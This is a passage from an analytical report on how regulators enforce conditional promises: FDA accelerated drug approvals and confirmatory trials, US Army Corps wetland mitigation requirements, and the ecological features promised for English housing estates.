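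China's record on enforcement is harder to judge. *Characteristics, clinical evidence and implementation effects of conditional approvals for drugs* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that the regulator had not withdrawn any of the 103 conditional approvals it granted from 2020 to 2023, though one company withdrew a drug itself after its trial failed. The regulator often sets a time limit, typically four or five years, so many of the approvals had not yet reached a deadline that would have required it to act.

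### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which addressed the start of confirmatory trials, reporting on their progress and the withdrawal of accelerated approvals.

FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, though finishing the trial remains a condition of the approval. Draft guidance described in *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) sets three tests for "underway": the trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion likely, and enrolment must have begun. If FDA decides that a drug needs a trial underway and there isn't one, it does not intend to approve the drug until there is, according to guidance quoted by Clinical Leader (2026). The contractor Premier Research describes a drug with a decision due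 in 2024 that FDA turned down because the confirmatory part of its trial had not begun enrolling.

The law lets FDA decide when to require an ongoing confirmatory trial. Experts at a National Academies meeting wanted FDA to require one by default and explain any exceptions publicly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Should Explain Why An Ongoing Trial Is Not Required*.

Companies must report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA can set enrolment targets and interim milestones, and a company that does not pursue its trial with "due diligence" can lose the approval even if no trial has failed. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025* says that an internal council discussed the new progress reports, but not how many the agency had received or how the trials were progressing.

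The law replaced a vague right to a hearing on withdrawals with a list of steps. FDA must give notice and reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments. It must also convene an advisory committee if the company asks for one and no committee has already considered the matter. Congress set no time limits for these steps.

### The effect of starting early

The case for requiring confirmatory trials to start early rests on FDA's record with cancer drugs. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that conversion to full approval took an average of 3.0 years when the trial was running at approval and 4.9 years when it was not. FDA officials gave nearly identical medians in 2022. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found a wider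 gap among 102 converted indications, 2.8 years against 5.6. The pattern also appears in China, where 23 of the 25 completed confirmatory trials had begun by the time the company applied for conditional approval.

Part of this effect comes directly from the start date. A four-year trial leaves three years of uncertainty after approval if it begins a year before, and five if it begins a year after. But companies with promising drugs may also plan better and start sooner, so requiring every company to start early might not save two years in every case.

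Among withdrawn drugs, FDA reported a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years when a trial was running and 7.3 years when one was not. The second figure is less reliable because it comes from only ten indications, which were withdrawn after 1.3 to 12.5 years.

Much of the improvement began before FDORA, so it doesn't by itself show that the law sped things up. Three-quarters of the cancer indications that had converted by 2022 already had a trial running when FDA approved them. Withdrawals also rose before Congress acted. The HHS OIG found that 13 percent of all accelerated approvals had been withdrawn by May 2022, and that half of those withdrawals had come since January 2021. In April 2021, FDA reviewed six cancer indications with disappointing trials, and several companies gave up indications voluntarily.

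According to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*, 10 of the 11 new products approved in 2023, the first full year under the law, had confirmatory trials underway or finished at approval. The law may not explain the increase from three-quarters. Trials that were enrolling patients in 2023 had usually taken a long time to plan, so many must have been in preparation before the law passed. With only 11 products, the increase could also be due to chance.

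Conversion times have fallen too, though it is unclear by how much. Ronnebaum found a median of 45.9 months for approvals from 1992 to 2014 and 33.6 months for those from 2015 to 2025. The recent median is biased downward because it leaves out drugs still awaiting conversion. A drug approved in 2022, for example, is counted only if it converted within about three years. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, a study of cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2017 found that the time to conversion rose over the period, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years. Only ten indications in that group lost approval.

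Most likely, FDA and some companies had already begun to move faster, and the law made their better practices enforceable. The law can't be fairly tested until the trials for drugs approved in 2023 and 2024 are due.

### When a company refuses to withdraw

Companies seldom fight a withdrawal. In 92 percent of the cases Ronnebaum examined, they gave up the approval voluntarily after the FDA recommended withdrawal. The exceptions matter because a company considering refusal can learn from them how many more months of sales it might gain.

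FDA has had to force a withdrawal three times. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) reports how long each took from proposal to final decision: 11 months for Avastin's use in breast cancer, withdrawn in 2011; 30 months for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, withdrawn in 2023; and 7 months for the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, withdrawn in 2024. Pepaxto was the only one withdrawn under the new procedure.

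FDA approved Pepaxto in February 2021 for patients with multiple myeloma who had already had at least four treatments. In the confirmatory trial, the drug did not meet its goal of delaying the cancer's growth, and patients taking it appeared to die sooner than those on an existing drug. In September 2022, FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 2 that the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks. FDA sent the maker, Oncopeptides, a notice proposing to withdraw the approval on 7 July 2023. Oncopeptides appealed within a month and met officials on 2 October, and FDA announced its final decision to withdraw the approval on 23 February 2024.

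The seven-month figure therefore leaves out most of the delay. More than sixteen months passed between the advisers' vote and the withdrawal, ten of them before the formal process began. Pepaxto was also easier to withdraw quickly, because the advisers had already met and FDA did not have to convene them again. Nearly five months of the formal process passed between the meeting with the company and the decision, a stage for which the law sets no deadline.

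A slower process gives a company a chance to show that FDA is wrong, and experts can read the same trial differently. According to BioWorld, while FDA was trying to withdraw Pepaxto, European advisers cited the same trial when they recommended approving the drug for more patients.

Delay also harms patients. Al-Faruque describes a study of five cancer indications that lost approval after failed trials. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 46 months, and the drugs accounted for 26 percent of the treatments that patients began in that period.

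FDA staff call an approval "dangling" if it continues after its trial has failed to confirm a benefit, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). The lung cancer drug Lumakras is in a similar position. FDA gave it accelerated approval in May 2021 and later refused to convert it, citing possible bias in the confirmatory trial. Instead of withdrawing the drug, FDA required another trial, due by February 2028. If that trial finishes on time, Lumakras will have been on sale for almost seven years without confirmation.

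The accelerated approval of Ocaliva, a drug for a chronic liver disease, lasted even longer. IntuitionLabs reports that FDA granted it in 2016 and that it ended in November 2025 at the agency's request, after nine years in which the company had not verified a benefit. The maker of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm stopped selling it and ended the confirmatory trial, so the evidence that patients were promised in 2021 will probably never exist.

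### Sarepta's drugs for muscular dystrophy

Sarepta Therapeutics sells several treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys muscle. Patients lack a working form of the protein dystrophin. Three of the drugs, Exondys 51, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, help the body make a shortened version of it, each in patients with particular mutations. FDA accepted an increase in dystrophin as the surrogate.

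Exondys 51 has been on sale since 2016. In August 2026, Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) still described its approval as accelerated and said it "may be contingent" on confirmatory trials. According to BioPharma Dive, the study the company owed for Exondys 51 compares different doses. Such a study could show a benefit if a higher dose works better, but if all the doses perform equally, it would be hard to tell whether they all work or none does.

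Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, approved in 2019 and 2021, were tested in a placebo-controlled trial called Essence, which took nine years. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its main endpoint because patients on the drugs did not climb four steps significantly faster than those on placebo. That endpoint had changed less than a year before the results, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*.

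Sarepta Therapeutics blamed the COVID-19 pandemic for the trial missing its goal and said that a meaningful effect appeared once it excluded the affected data. The company could be right, since the pandemic disrupted many trials. But excluding data after a trial has missed its goal can also make a weak drug look effective, and only someone with access to the full data can tell which happened here.

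In June 2026, FDA accepted for review Sarepta's applications to convert both approvals to full ones. Its decision is due by 28 February 2027, according to *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026) by PPMD, a charity for families affected by Duchenne. If FDA refuses, the drugs could be pulled from the market, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*. Doctors can keep prescribing both until FDA decides.

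The failed trial has had little visible effect on sales. Revenue from Sarepta's three dystrophin drugs fell about 3 percent, from $238.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, just before the company announced the result, to $230.6 million in the second quarter of 2026. Families with no good alternative may reasonably keep using a drug that might help, but this means regulators can't count on the market to enforce the condition.

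FDA did act on Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, but for safety reasons. It first approved Elevidys in 2023, at a price of $3.2 million per patient. BioPharma Dive reports that the treatment fell short in its late-stage trial. In June 2024, FDA nevertheless extended its use to patients who could no longer walk. After reports of deaths from liver failure, Sarepta paused treatment in that group, and FDA removed the group from the label in January 2026. Elevidys remains on sale for patients who can walk. Withdrawing a gene therapy also achieves less than withdrawing a pill, because patients who have already received it can't discontinue it.

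### What counts as confirmation

A company can complete its confirmatory trial and win full approval without showing that patients live longer. In a study of conversion times, Tibau and colleagues found that only 34 of the 102 cancer indications converted to full approval by August 2024 had confirmatory trials that showed a significant gain in survival. Just 35 of the confirmatory trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024) covers 46 indications with more than five years of follow-up. FDA had converted 63 percent of the 46 to full approval, but only 43 percent of the 46 had shown a gain in either survival or quality of life.

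The gap exists because FDA often accepts a second surrogate. The most common is *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. FDA has also converted accelerated approvals to regular ones based on response rate, the same measure it used for many of the original approvals.

Mehta defended this practice to The Cancer Letter. Some cancers are so rare that a randomised trial may be impossible. If a drug shrinks most patients' tumours, and longer follow-up shows that the tumours stay small, FDA may reasonably conclude that the drug helps. Survival can also be a poor test when patients live for many years and later take several other drugs, which make a difference between the groups harder to detect. A trial may find no significant gain in survival even if the drug does prolong life.

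These are good reasons to accept a surrogate in some cases, but *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes the link between surrogates and survival in cancer as weak to moderate. If response rate was too uncertain to justify full approval, measuring it again in more patients gives a more precise estimate but doesn't show that it predicts survival. A randomised trial of progression-free survival adds more, because it has a control group and can reveal harms that a small trial would miss.

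IntuitionLabs reports that the confirmatory trial of Andexxa, a drug that reverses the effects of blood thinners, found blood clots in 14.6 percent of patients who received it and 6.9 percent of those who received usual care. Andexxa went on sale in 2018, and its approval ended in December 2025.

If an accelerated approval has been converted to regular approval, patients know that FDA was satisfied, but they have to look at the confirmatory trial's endpoint to see what the company showed. A regulator that wants to know whether a drug prolongs life has to specify, when it grants accelerated approval, that the trial must measure survival.

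Some drugs never face a confirmatory trial because FDA gives them ordinary approval on a surrogate endpoint. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025, which found that this was the more common route in recent years for drugs approved on surrogates. FDORA's stricter rules do not apply to those drugs. The study does not show that companies chose ordinary approval to avoid the rules, but tightening the conditions on accelerated approval is less useful if FDA can grant ordinary approval without them.

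### What early access gained

The strongest argument for the pathway is that some of its drugs save lives and patients got them years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

Naci and colleagues made a narrower estimate, for patients on Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. They modelled how much longer patients lived because they could get drugs before full approval, using 90 cancer indications that FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. By their estimate, about 179,000 patients gained 76,164 years of life in total, an average of about five months each.

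The benefit varied widely among patients, however. About 45 percent took drugs for indications with a proven survival benefit, and 17 percent took drugs for indications that later lost approval. Three approvals accounted for 68 percent of all the years of life gained: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

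The model depends on some generous assumptions. For example, when a prescription could have been for more than one indication, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit. The model also measures only length of life, so it misses any drug that made patients feel better without helping them live longer.

One could conclude from these figures that FDA should accept plenty of failures to get a few drugs like pembrolizumab early. FDA's Julia Beaver made roughly this case in 2022, when about 12 percent of cancer indications had lost approval. She called that rate an appropriate trade-off and said some might think FDA was being too cautious. A regulator that never had to withdraw an accelerated approval would probably be making patients wait too long for good drugs.

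FDA can to some extent tell the good drugs from the bad ones in advance, which weakens that argument. Tibau and colleagues scored the early trials on a standard European scale of clinical benefit, and indications with low scores had more than four times the odds of later losing approval. But two-thirds of the indications scored low, and most of those still converted to regular approval. If FDA had refused all of them, many drugs it later confirmed would have stayed off the market for years.

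Being willing to accept many failed drugs does not justify accepting late confirmatory trials. Patients gain those extra years because FDA approves a drug early, and they would gain just as many if the trial were already running. Pemetrexed's trial, for example, was underway when FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for lung cancer in 2018, according to the agency's list in The Cancer Letter, and FDA converted the approval to a regular one about eight months later.

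## Wetlands that developers must replace under US permits

FDA can withdraw a drug if its maker never runs a promised trial, but a wetland that has been built over is gone, so the public depends on its replacement. Federal permits have required replacements since the 1970s, but in 2005 auditors found that the agency in charge rarely checked whether developers had delivered them. Checking has improved since, most clearly at sites run by companies that restore wetlands as a business, because the agency can cut off their income. There is much less evidence on how many replacements work as wetlands.

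### Three ways to replace a wetland

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act generally prohibits anyone from putting soil, rock or other fill into federally protected wetlands and streams without a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. People need these permits for driveways and golf courses as well as large developments. In fiscal 2023, the Corps permitted permanent or temporary damage to more than 73,000 acres, according to *Clean Water Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

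An applicant must first avoid damage where practicable and then minimise it. For the damage that remains, the Corps can require *compensatory mitigation*: restoring, creating or protecting wetlands or streams elsewhere to offset the loss. If there is no good measure of the lost wetland's functions, the minimum is one acre for each acre destroyed. The Corps must require more where necessary to account for the risk of failure or the years a new wetland takes to mature (eCFR, *General compensatory mitigation requirements*). These rules don't protect wetlands that federal law doesn't cover. In September 2026, EPA and the Army proposed definitions that environmental groups say would remove protection from seasonal wetlands (Allen 2026, *EPA, Army propose alternative draft definitions for 'WOTUS'*).

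A developer can do the replacement work itself, in which case it stays legally responsible for the result. It can also buy credits from a *mitigation bank*, usually a company that restores a large site and sells the improvement in units. Or it can pay an *in-lieu-fee programme*, run by a government agency or a nonprofit, which collects fees from several developers and does the work later. Once the developer has bought its credits and the Corps has the paperwork, that responsibility passes to the bank or programme. If the new wetland then fails, the Corps has to pursue the seller of the credits.

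| Route | Who owes the wetland | When the work happens | What the Corps can suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does the work | The developer | After the Corps issues the permit | The permit, which matters little once the building is finished |
| Mitigation bank | The bank, once it has sold the credits | Usually begins before the bank sells most of its credits | Further credit sales |
| In-lieu-fee programme | The programme, once it has sold the credits | Usually after the programme has collected enough fees | Further credit sales |

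### What the files showed in 2005

GAO's *Wetlands Protection* (2005) examined 152 permits from fiscal 2000 that required developers to replace wetlands themselves. The permits came from seven of the Army Corps of Engineers' 38 districts, and GAO chose that year so that developers would have had time to start the work and report on it. The Corps had required monitoring reports for 89 of the permits, but only 21 of those files contained one. Only 23 of the 152 files (15 percent) showed that the Corps had inspected the site.

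GAO's figures show that checking was uneven across districts. A report or an inspection appeared in 39 files, 27 of them from Jacksonville and Wilmington. In the other five districts, 12 of 107 files contained either one, including none of the 26 files from New Orleans.

In May 2000, for example, the Corps let a developer in Florida fill more than 430 acres of wetland for a residential golf community. In return, the developer had to enhance more than 1,000 acres of wetland, create another 13 and report every year for five years. The Corps's file contained no reports and no sign of an inspection, so it doesn't show whether the developer met these conditions.

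The true rate of checking may have been even lower, because some districts could not find the files GAO asked for. Jacksonville lacked complete files for 13 permits. New Orleans could not identify the relevant permits in its database, so its staff chose which files the auditors saw.

The Corps monitored banks more closely. Of the 60 banks that owed reports, 42 had sent at least one, although the Corps had inspected only 31 of the 85 banks in the review. Five of the six in-lieu-fee arrangements that owed reports had sent one, and the Corps had inspected 5 of the 12 arrangements overall.

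District officials blamed limited resources and contradictory instructions. The Corps's procedures described inspections as essential but also ranked them as low-priority work, which staff should do only after meeting their targets for issuing permits. Officials said they had previously been told that doing too much low-priority work would cost them part of their budget. In 1988 and 1993, GAO had already criticised the Corps for putting permits ahead of compliance.

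Enforcement was rarer than inspection. The seven districts took no enforcement action over their permits in fiscal 2003, according to data that covered lawsuits and penalties but not suspended or revoked permits. A Corps manager said suspensions and revocations were rare.

In some cases the Corps had not set requirements it could enforce. Several permits did not specify what work the developer had to do or when it had to finish. Such conditions would be hard to breach, and they would fail the English planners' test of being "precise" and "enforceable". Twenty-one of the 85 banks, all in Minnesota, had no formal agreement with the Corps. In New Orleans, an in-lieu-fee arrangement without an agreement had collected about $1 million since 1994, and officials could not give GAO any other information about how they had overseen it.

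### What had improved by 2026

GAO's second review, published in April 2026, covered 85 files from Jacksonville, Omaha and St. Paul for 28 banks, 27 in-lieu-fee sites and 30 projects that developers ran themselves. Every bank with at least a year of active monitoring had submitted at least one report, and the Corps had inspected all or nearly all of these banks. In St. Paul and Omaha, nearly all the developers had reported at least once. GAO uses "nearly all" for 76 to 99 percent, which is seven or eight of St. Paul's nine developer files.

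The Jacksonville district's developer files did not consistently contain reports. The district oversees more of these projects than any other and receives hundreds of reports a year, and officials said they lacked the capacity to check that every one had arrived. They choose which sites to inspect by risk, based on monitoring results and earlier problems. This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, but a developer's failure to report may itself be a sign of trouble, and a district can't act on a missing report if it doesn't notice that the report is missing.

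Neither review shows how the Corps performs nationally. In 2005, GAO picked seven districts that handled a lot of mitigation, and so many files were missing that it did not project its results even to those districts. A senior Corps official said the findings probably held elsewhere. The 2026 review covered at most 11 files of each type from each of three districts. It also left out banks that the Corps had terminated, which probably include some of the worst failures. Both reviews counted a file as containing reports if it had at least one, even if the developer owed five.

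GAO generally avoided comparing the two sets of results because it had chosen the districts and files differently, but St. Paul and Jacksonville were in both. In 2005, St. Paul had received 2 of the 19 reports that developers owed, and had inspected 1 of 31 developer projects and 3 of 23 banks. In the 2026 review, it had inspected nearly all of the developer projects and every bank that had completed a year of monitoring. The later sample is small, but the change is too large to dismiss as chance in which files were chosen. St. Paul had also set up a central team around 2023 to find every bank and in-lieu-fee site that lacked a report or needed an inspection. Jacksonville had the best reporting record of the seven districts in 2005, with 11 of 16 required reports on file, but was the weakest of the three districts in 2026.

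### Stopping a bank's sales

Between the two reviews, the Corps and EPA replaced several overlapping guidance documents with a binding rule, *Compensatory Mitigation for Losses of Aquatic Resources* (2008). It requires measurable ecological standards, regular monitoring and permit conditions that the Corps can enforce. Under the rule, developers should normally buy bank credits if suitable ones are available, in-lieu-fee credits if not, and do the work themselves only if neither is available. When the agencies issued the rule, developers' own projects still supplied most of the replacement acreage.

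The agencies preferred banks because a bank has to do much of its work before it gets paid. Under eCFR's *Mitigation banks and in-lieu fee programs*, the bank first signs an agreement with the Corps, secures its land and arranges financial backing. The Corps may then let it sell a limited share of the credits it expects to earn. To sell more, the bank must show it has reached a milestone, such as finishing construction or establishing the right plants, and the Corps must approve each release. The release schedule should hold back a significant share of the credits until the site meets all of its ecological standards.

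Suppose a bank expects to earn 100 credits. The Corps might release 15 at the start, 35 in stages as the bank builds and plants the wetland, and the last 50 when the wetland meets its standards. If the plants die after the Corps releases the first 50 credits, the bank can't sell the other 50 until it replaces the plants.

A bank therefore has a reason to want inspections, because it can't sell its next credits without the Corps's approval, whereas a developer who has already finished building gains nothing from one. Officials in Omaha told GAO that they inspect banks and in-lieu-fee sites mainly when the sponsor (the organisation running the site) asks to release credits.

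The Corps can also stop a mitigation bank from selling credits that the Corps has already released. In July 2016, inspectors from the Jacksonville district found so many exotic plants at one bank that it no longer met its standards. The Corps suspended all of the bank's credit sales until the problem was resolved. The bank's sponsor sent the Corps a plan to remove the plants in stages and began the work. In December, inspectors returned, found that the site was improving and lifted the suspension.

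The episode took about five months, while the formal process alone for withdrawing Pepaxto took FDA more than seven. The Corps did not have to take the bank to court or shut it down, and the bank could regain its income by doing the work it owed. However, the Corps lifted the suspension because the site was improving, which is a lower standard than requiring the problem to be resolved. GAO does not report whether the exotic plants later came back, or how often districts suspend sales.

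Once a bank has sold its last credit, it still has to look after the land, but the Corps can no longer put pressure on it by suspending sales at that site. Selling credits early also lets developers destroy some wetlands before the replacements have matured.

In-lieu-fee programmes carry more of this risk because they usually collect the money before they do the work. The 2008 rule limits how many credits they can sell in advance. A programme must buy land and finish its first improvements by the third full growing season after its first advance sale in an area, unless the Corps gives it longer. If the programme still owes wetlands by then and the Corps refuses more time, the Corps must direct it to spend the money on other mitigation.

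### Gaps in money, standards and timing

If a developer or bank goes bankrupt or walks away, fines and suspended sales will not get the wetland built. The rule therefore requires *financial assurance*, which is money set aside, for example through a bond or an escrow account, so that someone else can finish the work. If a permit requires this assurance, the developer must have it in place before starting the damaging work. The Corps can waive the requirement if it has another strong guarantee, such as a formal commitment from a government agency.

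The Corps can't collect this money itself, because federal law would send it to the Treasury. According to slides published by the National Association of Wetland Managers, a bond must instead pay a trust or a third party that has agreed to finish the project. The slides also rank responses to a failing bank from least to most risky. Delaying credits comes first, and calling in the financial assurance comes second to last, just before ending the bank's agreement. If the Corps follows that order, it may discover that a bond is too small only after the less risky options have failed.

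To prevent this, the rule requires the Corps to consider the full cost of a replacement project and to record how it set the amount. In its 2026 review, GAO found that files varied widely. One bank's file estimated the costs of construction, maintenance, monitoring, accounting and insurance, and documented a trust fund to cover them. A number of other plans described financial assurance in general terms without details about the project, and some gave a dollar total with no explanation. Officials said guidance from headquarters was unclear about which costs to include and whether the money had to be fully in place when the Corps approved the plan.

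Funding for the years after a site has met its standards was also patchy. Some files included a list of tasks and the cost of each, while others omitted who would pay for upkeep or deferred the plan until the project was nearly complete.

In several files, a standard in the approved mitigation plan had changed or disappeared by the time of a later monitoring report. This can be reasonable, since a drought may make the original target unrealistic, and officials in one district said they generally recorded such decisions in a memorandum or amended the agreement. But a site can also appear compliant because someone lowered the target, just as a late drug study can appear on time because FDA extended its deadline, and an inspector who reads only the latest report would not know that the target had changed.

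Congress asked GAO to examine when developers and banks start and finish mitigation compared with when the permitted damage occurs, but GAO could not do so because the Corps has no comprehensive data. The Corps's regulations do not require developers to say when they begin, and districts may not ask them to report when they finish. Each of the three districts tracks parts of the timeline for its own purposes, but headquarters does not combine the information. The Corps has more data on its own approval times. Since 2020 it has tracked how many decisions on proposed banks and in-lieu-fee programmes it reaches within 550 days of public notice.

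Under the rule, mitigation should happen before or alongside the damage "to the maximum extent practicable". FDA's figures on late studies have many flaws, but they start from a recorded due date. The Corps has no national equivalent, so no one can calculate how often replacement wetlands are completed on time.

As of March 2026, the Corps had fully carried out only one of the three recommendations GAO made in 2005, which was to make sure that banks and in-lieu-fee programmes had approved agreements. The two still open were to provide clearer guidance, including on what staff should do when a report doesn't arrive, and to set targets for reviewing reports and inspecting sites.

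The Corps also builds its own levees, navigation channels and other water projects. According to GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2026), the Corps decided that 30 percent of the projects it sent to Congress from 2020 to 2025 needed a mitigation plan. For the others, the Corps's reports generally did not clearly record a finding that no mitigation was needed, although the law requires one. GAO recommended guidance on how to document and justify those findings, and the Army declined.

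### How well negotiation works

Corps officials have a reasonable explanation for the lack of penalties. They told GAO in 2005 that when they find a developer or bank has not done the work, they contact it, agree on a remedy and set a date, which is usually enough. Referring a case to the Justice Department can occupy staff for months, and any fine goes to the Treasury instead of paying for restoration. In 2026, officials in all three districts again said that they negotiate first, although they can now impose penalties of up to $68,446 a day for each violation.

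Enforcement sometimes works. In October 2021, inspectors in St. Paul found that a mitigation bank had not put up the signs, numbered fence posts and survey posts that its agreement required. The district asked the sponsor to fix this by December or face a possible suspension of credit sales, and a later inspection confirmed that it had. But the repair was cheap, and the sponsor stood to lose income if it refused. St. Paul's central team found that about 75 percent of the banks and in-lieu-fee sites it was monitoring were "mostly or fully compliant". About a quarter were therefore less compliant than that, and St. Paul checks more thoroughly than most of the districts GAO has examined.

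A negotiated remedy may also fall short of the original promise. Officials in one district told GAO in 2005 that a developer might make up for a violation by creating a travelling exhibit to teach schoolchildren about wetlands. This may be better than a fine paid to the Treasury, but an exhibit does not store floodwater as a wetland would.

Officials can also negotiate only over failures they know about. *Galveston Bay Wetland Mitigation Assessment and Local Government Capacity Building* (Gonzalez, Kinney and colleagues, 2014) examined what the Corps would have known about compliance around Houston. The study used the full files for 123 permits issued between 1990 and 2012, most of them chosen at random. The Corps's database listed a compliance inspection for every one of these permits, but only 12 of the files contained evidence of one.

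Sixty-nine of the 123 permits required compensatory mitigation. The researchers judged 39 of the 69 (57 percent) to be out of compliance, and 26 of those had no record of any mitigation taking place. In 31 of the 39 cases, the developer had finished its own project but, according to the records, not the mitigation, so the Corps could no longer pressure the developer by threatening to stop construction.

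These figures describe paperwork and could be wrong in either direction. The researchers checked aerial photographs but did not visit any sites, and a developer that built a wetland without reporting it would look like one that built nothing. But if an older permit required monitoring without requiring the developer to submit the reports, they assumed the developer had done the work. They found no sign of unprofessional conduct by Corps staff and thought the district needed more resources.

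The acreage results are even less certain. The files contained evidence of about 187 acres of completed mitigation against 365 acres of permitted wetland damage, or roughly half an acre gained for each acre lost. But two large permits accounted for most of the shortfall, and without them the ratio rises to 1.1 acres gained per acre lost. The Corps's files do not establish what happened at those two sites, so the sampled projects may have halved the area of wetland they touched or roughly preserved it.

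Negotiation probably resolves many of the failures that inspectors find, especially at banks with credits left to sell. But few of the Houston files recorded an inspection, so officials there may never have learned of many other failures, and they could not negotiate over failures they didn't know about.

### Compliant sites and working wetlands

A site can meet every condition in its permit and still be a poor wetland. Morgan and Hough (2015), in *Compensatory Mitigation Performance*, call compliance with the permit "administrative performance" and the replacement of lost ecological functions "ecological performance". They cite an earlier review which found that weak standards had allowed regulators to count poor sites as successes. The fence posts in St. Paul fall under administrative performance, and the exotic plants in Jacksonville under ecological performance. The Corps could act on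 the plants only because the bank's agreement set a standard for vegetation.

Field visits in Oregon gave different results depending on what the inspector looked at. *Post Construction Compliance Monitoring Results of Projects Authorized* (Marshall 2010), a draft for the Oregon Department of State Lands, covers 83 permits under the state's own law, including both the developments and the wetlands meant to offset them. The percentages below leave out permits that the inspectors could not judge.

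| Standard | Development fully compliant | Replacement wetland fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 93% | 74% |
| Design | 93% | 82% |
| Water | not assessed | 72% |
| Vegetation | 76% | 48% |

Developers followed the plans for their own buildings and roads more closely than the plans for the replacement wetlands. For the wetlands, they did worst on vegetation, which has to survive, and best on design, which depends mostly on earth-moving.

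Even the 48 percent may be too high. Seven permits relied on bank credits, and Marshall assumed without checking that those banks met all their standards. If all seven are among the 13 permits counted as fully compliant on vegetation, only 6 of the other 20 passed. The season was also unusually wet, which probably made the sites look better supplied with water than they were. State staff chose the sites partly for convenience and judged most sizes by eye, so the numbers are rough. Marshall also cautions that whether a site complies does not determine whether it functions properly.

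There is some evidence from Ohio that banks produce better wetlands. Morgan and Hough compare two studies done there seven years apart. The share of bank sites that met vegetation standards tripled, while the success rate of developers' own projects fell by roughly 30 percent. The prospect of selling credits may make banks take more care, which would be consistent with these results. But the Ohio studies used different methods, so the size of the change is uncertain.

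Streams may be harder to replace than wetlands. Morgan and Hough describe a study of streams that coal companies in southern Appalachia had restored to make up for mining damage. The monitoring reports that the companies submitted showed poor water quality and poor biological condition at many sites, with no improvement during the monitoring period.

The evidence on whether the 2008 rule produced better wetlands is thin. Morgan and Hough reviewed 40 studies, and Hough, one of EPA's contacts for the rule, had good reason to look for signs of success. Only three of the studies were known to include any sites built after the rule, and none compared sites from before and after it. Only nine covered banks or in-lieu-fee sites, and only ten measured the same things at natural or other wetlands for comparison. GAO's 2026 review is more recent, but its auditors assessed the Corps's files and did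 not measure the condition of the wetlands.

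## Ecological measures promised in planning and environmental review

GAO's auditors judged replacement wetlands mainly from the Corps's files, whereas researchers in England visited 42 finished housing estates in the summer of 2024 to look for the hedges, ponds and bat boxes promised in the planning documents. They found about half of them. Such promises help developers win permission, but councils rarely check afterwards whether they are kept. In US federal environmental review, a promise to limit a project's harm can exempt it from a full study of its effects. Since 2025, no government-wide regulation has required agencies to monitor whether such promises are kept.

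### A survey of 42 estates

Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) carried out the survey for *Lost Nature*, a study commissioned by the wildlife campaign group Wild Justice. They chose five councils with different habitats and levels of pressure to build, then six to ten estates from each. Every estate had to have at least ten homes, permission dating from 2012 or later, and ecological conditions to check. The developer had to have finished the estate or at least a distinct phase of it. Together the estates had 5,935 houses and covered more than 291 hectares.

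The researchers walked every street and all the land open to the public. They checked each tree in public open space and searched every house for bird and bat boxes. At 38 of the 42 estates, two people visited, to reduce the chance of missing something. They left out private gardens, because a homeowner might have removed a tree the developer planted. They also excluded any feature they could not see well enough to judge.

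They counted trees and boxes one by one, giving a dead tree zero and a sickly one half a point. They scored each planned hedge, pond or meadow as present or absent, whatever its size, and occasionally gave half a point.

| Feature | Promised | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
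| Wildflower grassland | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Wet grassland in drainage areas | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Woodland-edge seeding | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Hedgehog highways (gaps in fences) | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| Hibernation sites for reptiles and amphibians | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Chapman and colleagues put overall compliance at 53 percent, or 34 percent without trees. Both figures depend heavily on the most numerous features. Trees make up about three-quarters of all items counted, and bird and bat boxes make up more than half of the rest. Without trees or boxes, compliance is 44 percent. These percentages don't measure ecological value, since a missing bat box counts as much as a missing pond. An estate could also score well because its developer had promised very little.

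The best estate had 95 percent of its promised features and the worst had none. The worst was a small site where the developer had demolished a building with a bat roost and was supposed to install three bat boxes to compensate. Average scores for the five councils ranged from 44 to 64 percent. There was no significant difference between national, regional and local builders, but the sample included only six local builders, which may be too few to detect a real difference.

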